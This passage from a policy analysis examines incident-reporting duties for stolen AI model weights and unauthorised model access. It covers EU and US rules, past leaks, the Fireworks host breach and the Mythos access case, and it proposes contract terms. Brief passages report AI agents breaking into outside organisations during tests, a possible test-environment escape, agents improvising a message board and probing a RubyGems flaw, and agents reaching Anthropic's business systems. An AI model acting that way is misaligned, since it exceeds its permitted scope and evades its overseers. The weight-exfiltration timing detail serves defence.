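None of these rules clearly requires the software company to tell the model's developer. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Article 53 requires a model's developer to document the model's capabilities and limits for companies that build on it. Under both articles the information goes to the software company, and neither expressly requires notice of a security incident. The developer receives the software company's report only if the company chooses to send it or has agreed to by contract.

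If the developer does find out, it has to decide whether Article 55 requires it to report. It might conclude that the model followed its instructions correctly and that the intruder caused the death. But Commitment 9 covers indirect involvement, so a signatory should probably still report within ten days of learning that its model was involved. The AI Office would then have one report from the developer and another from the software company, passed on by the national authority. Its staff would have to notice that both concerned the same death.

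The host knows most about the break-in, but the AI Act does not directly require it to report. A written agreement under Article 25(4) might require it to tell the software company, and it would probably also have to report to a cybersecurity authority under NIS2. If the intruder had also copied the model's weights, the developer might learn that its software customer had been attacked but not that the weights had been stolen.

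Many supply chains have even less protection:

- Deployers have these duties only for high-risk systems, so a company that uses a chatbot to write advertisements doesn't have to tell anyone.
- Providers that already report under equivalent EU laws, such as NIS2 or DORA, generally report only fundamental rights breaches under Article 73.
- Article 25(4) exempts suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is itself a general-purpose model.
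- Tern has no duty under Article 25(4) because its software monitors the developer's servers and isn't part of a high-risk system. The developer would have to negotiate its own notice terms with Tern.

Until December 2027, the ambulance service has no practical duty under the AI Act to report the death. It could still use a reporting channel if the developer has one.

Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that people who can't get a developer to act can go directly to the AI Office. Companies that build on a model can complain that its developer has broken Articles 53 to 55. Engineers, contractors and others who work with a developer can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool, which might expose a theft the developer had kept quiet, for example if one of Tern's engineers knew about it. The complaints channel is less useful as an early warning,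 because a company must suspect a breach of the Act before it can complain, and it may know only that something has gone wrong.

### Companies that did not sign, and models not yet released

Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Article 55 still applies to companies that do not sign, but the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they can demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods.

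A developer that has not signed the code has no five-day deadline for reporting weight theft. It must report "without undue delay", but only incidents that meet the Act's definition of a serious incident. A theft that causes no visible harm may not meet that definition, so the AI Office might hear about a theft from a signatory but not about an equally dangerous one from a non-signatory.

The code also allows for simpler rules for small and medium-sized companies, which may be exempted from some of the reporting commitments. For stolen weights, these exemptions carry the same risk as the revenue threshold in the state laws.

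The number of companies covered could change too. The experts who led drafting of the safety and security chapter assumed that the systemic risk rules would cover only 5 to 15 providers. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the computing threshold within a few years, and want the Commission to keep the rules focused on the most advanced models. That would spare smaller developers, but an older model could drop out of the reporting rules while its weights were still worth stealing.

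How the Act treats unreleased models is less clear. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers argue that this exemption covers the cybersecurity tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations in 2026 (covered in a later section). A Commission official disagrees, saying the Act can apply if a model escapes its test environment and the escape affects the EU market, according to a Euronews report summarised in Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

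The official's argument might not be enough for weight theft. A thief who copies an unreleased model from a research cluster may have no visible effect on the EU market for months. But a developer's newest model is often its most capable, and it may lack some of the safeguards the developer would add before release.

The code covers incidents during development better than the Act does. Commitment 9 applies to serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which, under the code's introduction, includes development before a model goes on the market. Signatories' safety frameworks also take into account the models they are developing or using. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act, so a signatory facing a fine could still rely on the Act's research exemption.

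It is also unclear whether the theft of a model that a company uses only internally must be reported. Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory text, excludes models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others, as long as they don't affect people's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". This suggests that an internal model with systemic risk is covered, but recitals guide interpretation and can't create a duty that the articles leave out. The AI Office should settle the question before such a theft happens.

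### What the Commission has asked since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce Article 55 on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents developers in dealings with the AI Office. (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but the press had reported the requests by the 26th.)

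Some of the requests went to developers of the most advanced models and dealt with weight theft. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the main question was how companies reduce the risk of humans or AI stealing a model, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission also asked about physical security, access for outside evaluators, and how developers monitor their models after release. Separate requests to more than 30 companies concerned copyright and training data.

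If a company doesn't answer a request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company. It can also evaluate a model itself or order a company to take specific measures. These powers let officials find weak security before a theft, which an incident report can't do. They help the AI Office learn of an undisclosed theft only if officials already suspect one.

The Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the 2026 break-ins, according to the Euronews report. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. The Next Web, which published the article, had not independently verified the report. Virkkunen confirmed in October that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, but she did not name the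 recipients. As of Hardwareluxx's October article, the Commission had not found a breach of the Act or imposed a penalty.

On 31 July, Commission officials said both companies had told them about their incidents before going public, according to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*. OpenAI formally reported the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was before August, so the Commission could not yet have fined OpenAI for failing to report the break-in.

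Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found in September that OpenAI had not formally reported two other incidents. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. In the other, according to independent researchers, the agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software components, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm an attempt to exploit flaws. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI.

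Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. That reading would be consistent with the Act, since an attempt to exploit a flaw may cause none of the listed harms. Under the code, such an attempt would probably be a near miss, which a developer has to mention only if it relates to a serious incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

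In the RubyGems case, outside researchers could study what the agents had done because the registry was a public service. When someone steals model weights from a private server, there may be no outsider who can tell the AI Office that the developer should have reported the theft.

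## Leaked and stolen model weights

Copying a model's weights leaves the developer's files intact and doesn't interrupt service to customers. The only evidence of the theft may be a log entry for a large outgoing transfer. This makes weight theft different from most of the data breaches that reporting laws were written for.

### How weight theft differs from a data breach

A developer can't make stolen model weights useless the way a company can reset stolen passwords or cancel stolen card numbers. It can cancel the login the thief used to prevent a second copy, but the first copy will run on any sufficiently powerful machines for as long as the thief keeps it. Withdrawing the model from sale doesn't affect that copy. The thief can also train it further so that it no longer refuses requests.

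Data breach laws usually require a company to notify the people whose personal information it has lost. Weights aren't normally a record about any particular person, so their theft alone leaves the developer with no one to notify under these laws. However, a model can memorise some personal details from its training data, which might interest a data protection authority. In an ordinary breach, the press and the government also learn what happened through the letters sent to thousands of customers. A developer that loses only weights sends no such letters, so it can keep the theft quiet much more easily.

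Copying is also quick. Take a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, stored at one byte each. The file is 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits:

| Connection speed | Time to copy the model |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.3 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 23 hours |
| 3.2 megabits a second | 30 days |

At the fastest of these speeds, a thief could make about 30 complete copies within a 72-hour reporting deadline. The slowest is roughly the speed of a single video stream, so a patient thief could hide the transfer in ordinary traffic. Reporting to an authority will therefore seldom prevent the copying, but it can still help police and other companies respond.

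### Two leaks by authorised recipients

The two best-known leaks happened without a break-in at the developer. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. On 3 March somebody posted a link on the anonymous message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights. The largest model was about 130 gigabytes, which takes about 17 minutes to copy at 1 gigabit per second.

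Users of the message board saw the leak first, and reporters soon after. Meta told the press that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but that it would keep sharing its models with researchers. It also sent takedown requests to websites, but these did not affect copies already downloaded. Meta had no AI-specific duty to report the leak to a government. In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how the company had assessed the risks before releasing the model.

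The second leak involved Mistral, a French developer. In late January 2024 an anonymous account uploaded a model called "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a Mistral model available only through paid access. On 31 January Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic" employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described the file as a watermarked and compressed version of an old model. Mistral didn't demand its removal, but Mensch suggested on the model's page that the uploader might consider giving credit.

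Mensch informed the public and Mistral's other customers at the same time, in his post. He didn't name the customer whose copy leaked or say whether it had warned Mistral. That customer was in the best position to detect the leak, since the file presumably left from a machine that it or its employee controlled.

The AI laws in the previous two sections would not clearly cover either kind of leak today. By a standard estimate, training the largest LLaMA model took about 5.5 × 10²³ computing operations, which is about a twentieth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and less than a hundredth of the American states' threshold. For a larger model, the EU code of practice refers to access or transfer by an "unauthorised actor". That may not describe an employee who was allowed to use the weights but not to publish them, although the code's purpose suggests that the leak should count.

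Both leaks became known because the leakers published the files. If the Mistral customer's employee had sold the model privately, the watermark would have helped only if Mistral had later obtained a copy.

### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

OpenAI had a real intruder, but no one has reported that model weights were taken. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an outsider had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. A Reuters investigation published by The Indian Express adds that the details concerned GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI told Reuters that the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company.

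According to the Times, executives told employees at a staff meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They didn't tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They didn't tell the FBI either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

The first reason follows the logic of data breach law, which requires notifying the people whose information was taken. The second is weaker. One purpose of an FBI investigation is to find out who a hacker works for, and a company that has seen only the intruder's activity on its own systems can easily get this wrong. Some people inside OpenAI were already worried about foreign governments. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, wrote a memo warning that China could infiltrate the company, and shared it with some board members after the intrusion.

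OpenAI responded differently to an incident in 2026. On 30 September, it found a recording device hidden behind a television in an executive conference room, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). OpenAI investigated, identified an engineer as a suspect and referred the matter to the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October. The US Department of Justice announced the charge four days later in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

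OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or copied weights, source code or customer data. According to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, his lawyer pointed out that the charge was under a recording statute and didn't allege theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign government. OpenAI still brought in investigators who could follow the case outside the company, which it had chosen not to do in 2023.

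### Models taken through a host

The closest recent parallel to weight theft from a supplier happened at Fireworks AI, a host with more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two separate break-ins. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October. The second began on 23 October at a cloud company that housed Fireworks' research and development machines, and the next day the intruder used that company's systems to reach those machines.

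Fireworks listed model weights among the compromised information, according to Inc. Russia. Seyfferth's *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (2026) also reports that the attack affected weights. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, mentions access to partly built models in some cases.

How serious this was depends on whose weights they were. Notion, which makes workplace software, used Fireworks to run open-weight models. Anyone can download those, so a stolen copy is worth little, but the theft of a model that a customer had trained further on its own data could be a real loss.

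The available dates show how unevenly the news travelled:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 October | The intruder reaches Fireworks' machines, and Fireworks detects suspicious activity |
| 30 October | Cursor, which makes a coding tool, notifies its own customers |
| 2 November | Notion hears of the incident |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that the intruder may have reached customer data |
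| 9 November | Fireworks publishes an updated notice |

Notion therefore waited nine days to hear of the incident and thirteen to learn that its customers' data might be involved. During that time, someone used credentials from the breach to publish a malicious extension for Cursor, which on 1 November blocked the last activity it had detected, according to Inc. Russia. A customer able to cancel its keys on 24 October would have been safer than one that first heard of the breach in November.

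UNN reports that Fireworks also informed law enforcement, and Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) describes notices to customers on 9 November. Uber, another customer, is notifying nearly 150,000 drivers whose names, addresses and licence numbers were exposed. The drivers are notified because the data was about them, but a developer whose model was on the same machines would hear about the hack only if it was a customer or had some other agreement with Fireworks.

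### Khanna's letters and the public record

Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* reports that Representative Ro Khanna wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI on 30 September 2026. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to the companies' model weights, and for details of their defences. None of the companies had responded to Reuters' request for comment when the story appeared. As a member of the minority party, Khanna couldn't force them to answer his letters.

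Senators had sent similar questions in April to nine companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and xAI. They asked whether each company could prevent Chinese actors from stealing its models and whether it had a policy of notifying the government about threats, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026). Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reports that they also asked how many Chinese nationals had privileged access to weights. The senators wanted answers by 20 May.

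Khanna's request is more useful for measuring theft because it covers failed attempts. A company's claim that no attempt succeeded is fairly credible if it has detected and stopped hundreds of them, but a company that has never detected one may not be looking in the right places.

Alper writes that there are few known cases of malicious actors stealing weights so far, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies copying models through queries (covered in a later section).

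### Few thefts, or few detected?

Thefts of the most capable models are probably rare, because the files are large, few people need direct access to them, and running the models takes expensive hardware. OpenAI told Reuters that its main code repository doesn't contain model weights and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict access controls. Of the twelve company safety policies covered in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, all but the Korean company Naver's include measures to protect weights. A rival may also find it easier to download an open-weight model, or to copy a closed one by querying it, than to steal weights.

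A stolen model would be hard to hide if the thief sold access to it widely. Users recognised the leaked Mistral model from its answers within days, and they would probably notice if an unknown company sold a model that behaved just like a leading one.

But a government that used a stolen model quietly inside its own network wouldn't expose it to that kind of recognition. The first outsider to find the copy might then be a rival intelligence service. Gekker and colleagues call for governments to share classified threat intelligence with developers, who might otherwise have no way to learn of such a theft. The experts they consulted ranked information and incident sharing as the second most important priority in AI security.

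The low count is also less reassuring because theft can go undetected for a long time. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI secrets. He began uploading confidential files in May 2022, according to his indictment. Google found those uploads more than a year and a half later. The files were documents about Google's technology rather than weights, but Google has far more security staff than most AI developers.

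Outside researchers have found several other weaknesses. In July 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached OpenAI's main code repository. In October, the start-up Cathedral Systems said it had entered Anthropic's Slack channels. Researchers from Wiz, a cloud security company, reached customers' private models and data at the hosts Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP, according to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024). Wiz reported the flaws, and the hosts fixed them.

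A spy who got in the same way would have kept quiet, but these cases don't prove that any spy got in. The intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic apparently didn't reach weights. The cases suggest that the best-known developers guard their weights better than their messages and code, and that models customers keep with hosting providers may be easier to steal.

A security consultant told Mint that for every spy a company catches, there are half a dozen more. He runs a firm that sells threat assessments and gave no evidence for the ratio.

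Companies may also detect thefts and not disclose them. The public learned of the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI only through a newspaper, more than a year later. Because the rules mostly don't require companies to report weight theft that injures no one, the number of public cases depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose.

Few thefts of model weights have been confirmed, but this is weak evidence that thefts are rare. It is better evidence that stolen leading models are not in widespread commercial use, because people would probably notice. We can infer very little from it about quiet theft by governments or theft of smaller models from hosts.

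### A theft from a host, hour by hour

Suppose a developer in California lets a host run its 1.05-trillion-parameter model. The host serves a defence agency and several European customers, including a bank, and pays a subcontractor to watch its network. An intruder uses a login stolen from one of the host's administrators to copy the weights at 1 gigabit a second. The intruder takes nothing else, and nobody is hurt.

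The subcontractor notices an unexplained transfer at hour 10. It spends 14 hours ruling out a scheduled backup, then calls the host. The host can identify the files from the log, so it immediately accepts that someone has stolen them.

The table is based on some further assumptions. The storage system also holds some of the defence agency's covered information, and the host has accepted the defence clause. CIRCIA applies as proposed, the three state laws are in force, and the host counts as a cloud company under NIS2. The developer has signed the EU code and has no defence contract of its own. Hours run from the start of the copying, and each deadline is the latest permitted time.

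| Hour | Event, or who must tell whom | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copying begins | None |
| 2.3 | Copying ends | None |
| 10 | Subcontractor notices the transfer | None to call the host at once, unless their contract requires it |
| 24 | Subcontractor calls the host | Contract, if it covers this |
| 48 | Host sends a first notice to a national authority in the EU | NIS2 |
| 48 | Host tells the developer | Only a contract; this example assumes a 24-hour limit |
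| 82 | Subcontractor reports to the Department of Defense, then gives the host the incident number | Defence clause, if it is in the subcontract |
| 96 | Host reports to the Department of Defense | Defence clause |
| 96 | Host reports to CISA | CIRCIA, as proposed |
| 96 | Host sends the national authority a fuller notice | NIS2 |
| 168 | Developer reports to the EU's AI Office | Code of practice, on the broader reading |
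| About day 34 | Host sends the national authority a final report | NIS2 |
| Only after a resulting death or injury | Developer reports to New York and Illinois within 72 hours, and to California within 15 days, of the point at which each law starts the clock | State laws |

The first mandatory report to an authority is due almost 46 hours after the thief has the complete model. By hour 96, the host must have reported to three authorities, but none of them has to tell the developer.

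The bank probably has nothing to report under DORA, and the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply because the intruder used a stolen login rather than a flaw in a product. The Department may notify the defence agency, but the other customers may hear nothing. Without the notice requirement in the host's contract, the developer's five-day reporting period under the EU code might never begin.

If the subcontractor never calls the host but has the defence clause in its subcontract, it still has to report to the Department by hour 82 and pass on the incident number, which might prompt the host to investigate. If the host had no defence work, the subcontractor might have no duty to tell anyone, and the evidence of the theft could stay in its logs. Whether anyone has to be told about the theft could therefore depend on whether the host has a defence customer, even if that customer's business has nothing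 to do with the value of the weights.

The delay before the call matters even more when the copying is slower. At 100 megabits a second, the thief would have about 43% of the file at hour 10. If the subcontractor had called then, or had been allowed to cut the connection itself, the thief would have left with an incomplete model, which is much less useful. In the example, it calls at hour 24, about 40 minutes after the copying finishes. A 72-hour limit on reports to the government does not speed up that call.

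The developer's contract with the host could require anyone who monitors the host's network to stop any unexplained transfer from the systems that hold the weights before investigating it, and to call both companies within an hour of noticing it. False alarms would sometimes interrupt a legitimate backup, but that seems acceptable to protect a leading model.

The contract could also limit how fast data may leave those systems. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced such limits on its own systems. They work well for protecting weights because a model's answers are tiny compared with the model itself. At a limit of 10 megabits a second, the copying would take almost ten days, and the thief would have copied only about a tenth of the model when the subcontractor called at hour 24.

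## Access to Claude Mythos through a contractor in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations. Outsiders were reportedly using it the same day. Their access ran through several suppliers, only some of which had a contract with Anthropic.

### From a software component to a restricted model

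The events began with LiteLLM, an open-source component that connects software to AI models from many companies. On 24 March, attackers uploaded two tainted versions to PyPI, the public registry where programmers download Python software. The added code searched each machine for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

LiteLLM was itself breached through its supply chain. In *Security Townhall Updates*, its chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), blame a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code. The scanner could read the keys for publishing new versions of LiteLLM, so the attackers could take them. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* instead repeats a claim about fake security credentials from another supplier,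 Delve. LiteLLM's explanation is more specific, and its executives were working with outside investigators.

Sources disagree on how long the tainted versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, but the times given by NHS Digital (2026), which issues security alerts to England's health service, add up to almost three hours. A firm checking whether it was exposed is safer assuming the longer period. LiteLLM advised anyone who installed the component before 16:00 UTC that day to check.

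One of the victims was Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor described itself as one of thousands of affected companies. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), a machine-written summary, puts the number at more than 2,500.

A group using the name Lapsus$ then offered to sell what it said was Mercor's data, including nearly a terabyte of source code. WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach Puts AI Industry* (2026) reports that the thief was more likely TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM attack, or someone connected with it. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the published samples appeared to include Slack messages and internal support tickets.

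Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos regularly since its announcement. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), they combined information leaked from Mercor with the access of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models.

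### What Anthropic confirmed

In April, Anthropic's spokesperson confirmed only that the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The company had detected no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. The statement didn't name the vendor or mention Mercor.

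The group's claim to have had access is well supported, because it gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration also means Anthropic hadn't cut off the group's access by the time the group spoke to reporters.

Other parts of the story depend on Bloomberg's unnamed source, who claimed that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models and that it had not used Mythos for cybersecurity. According to Tom's Hardware, the group instead did tasks such as building websites, reportedly to avoid Anthropic's attention. Anthropic could check this if it or the vendor kept the prompts, but outsiders can't.

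The link to Mercor also comes from the source. It matters most for what follows because, if the contractor's access alone would have been enough, an earlier warning from Mercor would have changed nothing.

### Who knew, and when

| Date in 2026 | Who knew what |
|---|---|
| 24 March | LiteLLM's team knows of the tainted versions and works with PyPI to delete them |
| 31 March | Mercor tells its staff about a security incident |
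| 1 April | Mercor confirms the incident publicly |
| By 3 April | Meta has paused its work with Mercor; OpenAI is investigating its own exposure |
| By 4 April | Anthropic is also investigating the Mercor breach |
| 7 April | The forum's members start using Mythos |
| 21 April | Bloomberg publishes its report; Anthropic says it is investigating |

Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* gives the date of Mercor's public confirmation, and The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports Anthropic's investigation into Mercor.

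Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) carried Anthropic's confirmation of the Mythos investigation on 21 April, although CBS News dates the confirmation to 22 April. Anthropic therefore knew of the claim by 21 April and may have known earlier. On the public evidence, the users had access to the model for two weeks before anyone responsible for it acted.

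It is unclear when the vendor found out. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, notes that even the vendor's identity was uncertain. If the vendor and the contractor are the same company, one of its employees presumably knew from the first day, but an employee who was taking part would be unlikely to tell a manager.

The US National Security Agency and Center for AI Standards and Innovation reportedly had access to Mythos by 22 April. It is also unclear whether Anthropic told them about the group before Bloomberg's report.

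A dispute in June suggests that officials would have wanted to know about the April access. In The Washington Post's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*, White House officials said Anthropic had given them a list of 111 organisations due to receive advanced access to Mythos, later disclosed that about 50 more already had access, and took days to name them. A person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld a partner's name. These organisations were authorised recipients and had no connection to the forum. But if the officials are right, the list was incomplete, and they couldn't have used it to tell an authorised user from an intruder.

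### Neither weight theft nor an ordinary data breach

The group could send prompts to Mythos and read the answers, but it reportedly had no copy of the weights, so Anthropic could end the access by closing the route the group used. But some of the harm from such access can continue after the access ends.

In testing, Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Anyone who asked it for such flaws could keep the answers after losing access. The group had two weeks, which is a long time to collect flaws, so reports that it didn't ask for any are reassuring only if Anthropic has confirmed them from its logs.

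The Mercor incident, by contrast, was partly an ordinary data breach. The Next Web reports that it led to a class action on behalf of more than 40,000 people. But the information that reportedly helped the group reach Mythos was about a company's systems, so notifying every affected person by letter would not have warned Anthropic.

None of the reporting rules in the earlier sections clearly covers the access to Mythos:

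| Rule | Would someone have had to report the access? |
|---|---|
| US defence clause | Only if it affected covered defense information or a system that handled it under a defence contract |
| CIRCIA, as proposed | Perhaps, once in force, but Anthropic could say that the intruders never entered its own systems |
| NIS2 | Perhaps, if the vendor or Anthropic counts as a cloud company and the access exposed data connected with its service |
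| DORA | No, unless the access also affected a financial firm's critical services |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No, because its reporting duties began only in September |
| State AI laws | No; only California's was in force, and it requires a death or injury when someone gains access to weights |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably not, because using a model isn't access to its weights and the Act requires a listed harm |

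The version of New York's RAISE Act that lawmakers passed in 2025 came closest to covering the incident, because it listed unauthorised use of a frontier model. But it also required evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Anthropic's own reasons for restricting Mythos would have provided some, though the company could have cited the websites as evidence against such a risk.

The break-in at Mercor fits CISA's proposed rule under CIRCIA better, since one of CISA's examples is unauthorised access through a tampered software update. If the rule had been in force and covered Mercor, Mercor would have had to report the break-in to CISA within 72 hours. Anthropic would still have needed Mercor to tell it which Anthropic details had leaked.

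### What the suppliers would have had to pass on

LiteLLM's maintainers could warn users only in public, because the component is open source and they don't know who has downloaded it. They did this well, and by 27 March their notice included the affected versions, the signs of infection and advice to replace every password and key on an affected machine. But some firms may not have realised that the notice applied to them, because other software had installed LiteLLM on their machines automatically.

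Mercor knew who its customers were. Its spokesperson promised to communicate with them directly "as appropriate", which left Mercor to decide what to tell them. It may have told them more than it told the press, but on 3 April OpenAI was still trying to establish how the breach might have exposed its training data.

To be useful to Anthropic, a notice from Mercor had to list the systems the intruder had reached and the Anthropic material on each, including any messages or support tickets that described how Anthropic's systems worked. Mercor is badly placed to judge which of these details are sensitive, because a remark in an old chat may look trivial to Mercor but be valuable to someone who already has a contractor's access. It would be safer for Mercor to send copies of everything that concerned Anthropic and let Anthropic's security staff decide.

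Mercor told its staff about the breach on 31 March, a week before Anthropic announced Mythos. If Anthropic had received a list of the exposed details in the first days of April, it could have changed them before launch. It could have changed some of them even without a list, since the breach was public from 1 April and Anthropic had its own records of what it had shared with Mercor.

The vendor's part was harder. A monitor that looks for cyberattacks would not flag a request to build a website. The vendor might have noticed other signs, such as an account that was active while its owner was off duty, or a model meant for evaluation being used for unrelated work. Anthropic may have been able to see the requests, but only the vendor knew its employees' shifts and assignments. The vendor would have to call about such signs before it was sure, and these calls would often be false alarms.

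### Contract terms that would require notice

A developer can put these duties into its contracts without waiting for a new law. The table gives one workable version. The periods in it are suggestions, chosen with the dates of this case in mind.

| Term | What the supplier agrees to do | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Call the developer within 24 hours of reasonably suspecting a break-in or odd use of its systems; list the exposed material within another 72 hours and update the list as needed | More false alarms; early facts may be wrong |
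| Retained logs | Keep records of logins and file transfers for a year, where the employees they concern can't alter them, and share the relevant ones after an incident | Storage costs; the logs may help a thief |
| Named contacts | Give the developer the name of a security contact and a deputy, with a number that somebody answers at night, and receive the same in return | Hard for a small firm to staff; names go out of date |
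| Sub-suppliers | Put the same duties into contracts with any firm that handles the developer's material or logins | Large suppliers may refuse; open-source projects have no contract to change |

Under these terms, with the deadlines counted from Mercor's email to its staff, Anthropic would have received a call by 1 April and a first list by 4 April, three days before the launch. Counting only from when the supplier confirmed the loss would be much less useful, because Mercor's outside investigators were still working in April.

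How long to keep logs depends on how long an intruder can go unnoticed. Thirty days of logs would have covered all of the group's reported use of Mythos up to Bloomberg's report, but a group that never contacted a journalist might have continued for months. A year is a reasonable compromise, provided the logs record who used an account and when, and leave out the prompts unless the developer needs them. Prompts from a testing contractor may describe a model's weaknesses, so keeping a second copy of them adds a risk.

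Extending the duties to sub-suppliers follows the flow-down approach in the defence clause, but sub-suppliers should notify the developer as well as the firm directly above them. The duties should also cover firms that don't work on models. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a later case in which AI agents reportedly reached Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. For open-source components such as LiteLLM, a contract can at most require the supplier to keep a list of the components it uses, follow their security notices and tell the developer when one applies.

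Suppliers also have a commercial reason not to report incidents. WIRED reports that Meta's pause was indefinite and that contractors assigned to its projects couldn't log hours until the work resumed. Another supplier that saw this might well delay telling a developer about an incident until it had no choice. A developer could promise not to end a contract solely because of an incident that the supplier reported on time, while keeping the right to end it over a late report. This would only partly help, because the developer would still need to suspend the supplier's access during an investigation, and a small firm might not survive a long suspension.

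Mercor's customers compete with one another, which slows down any detailed notice. Mercor can't send Anthropic a folder that also contains Meta's plans, so it first has to sort the stolen material by customer. Lapsus$ claimed to have as much as four terabytes of it. Sorting would be faster if the contract required the supplier to store each customer's material separately. That costs more, but it limits what an intruder can reach with one stolen key. If every developer set its own deadlines and forms, a supplier with several customers could spend the first day on paperwork, so it would help if developers agreed on one form.

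A leading developer can usually insist on these terms with a small testing firm, whereas a hospital buying a standard cloud service has less bargaining power. But the firm may sign the terms and then lack the staff to comply. If a supplier has access to a model like Mythos, the developer should pay for the monitoring or provide access only through systems that the developer monitors itself.

Anthropic had given Mythos to Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and dozens of other organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a comparable tool. They would have had good reason to work faster if they had known that unauthorised people were using the same model. Contracts with suppliers would not have ensured that these organisations were warned. Only Anthropic could have told them, and it could promise to do so in its access agreements.

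## Break-ins by developers' own AI agents in 2026

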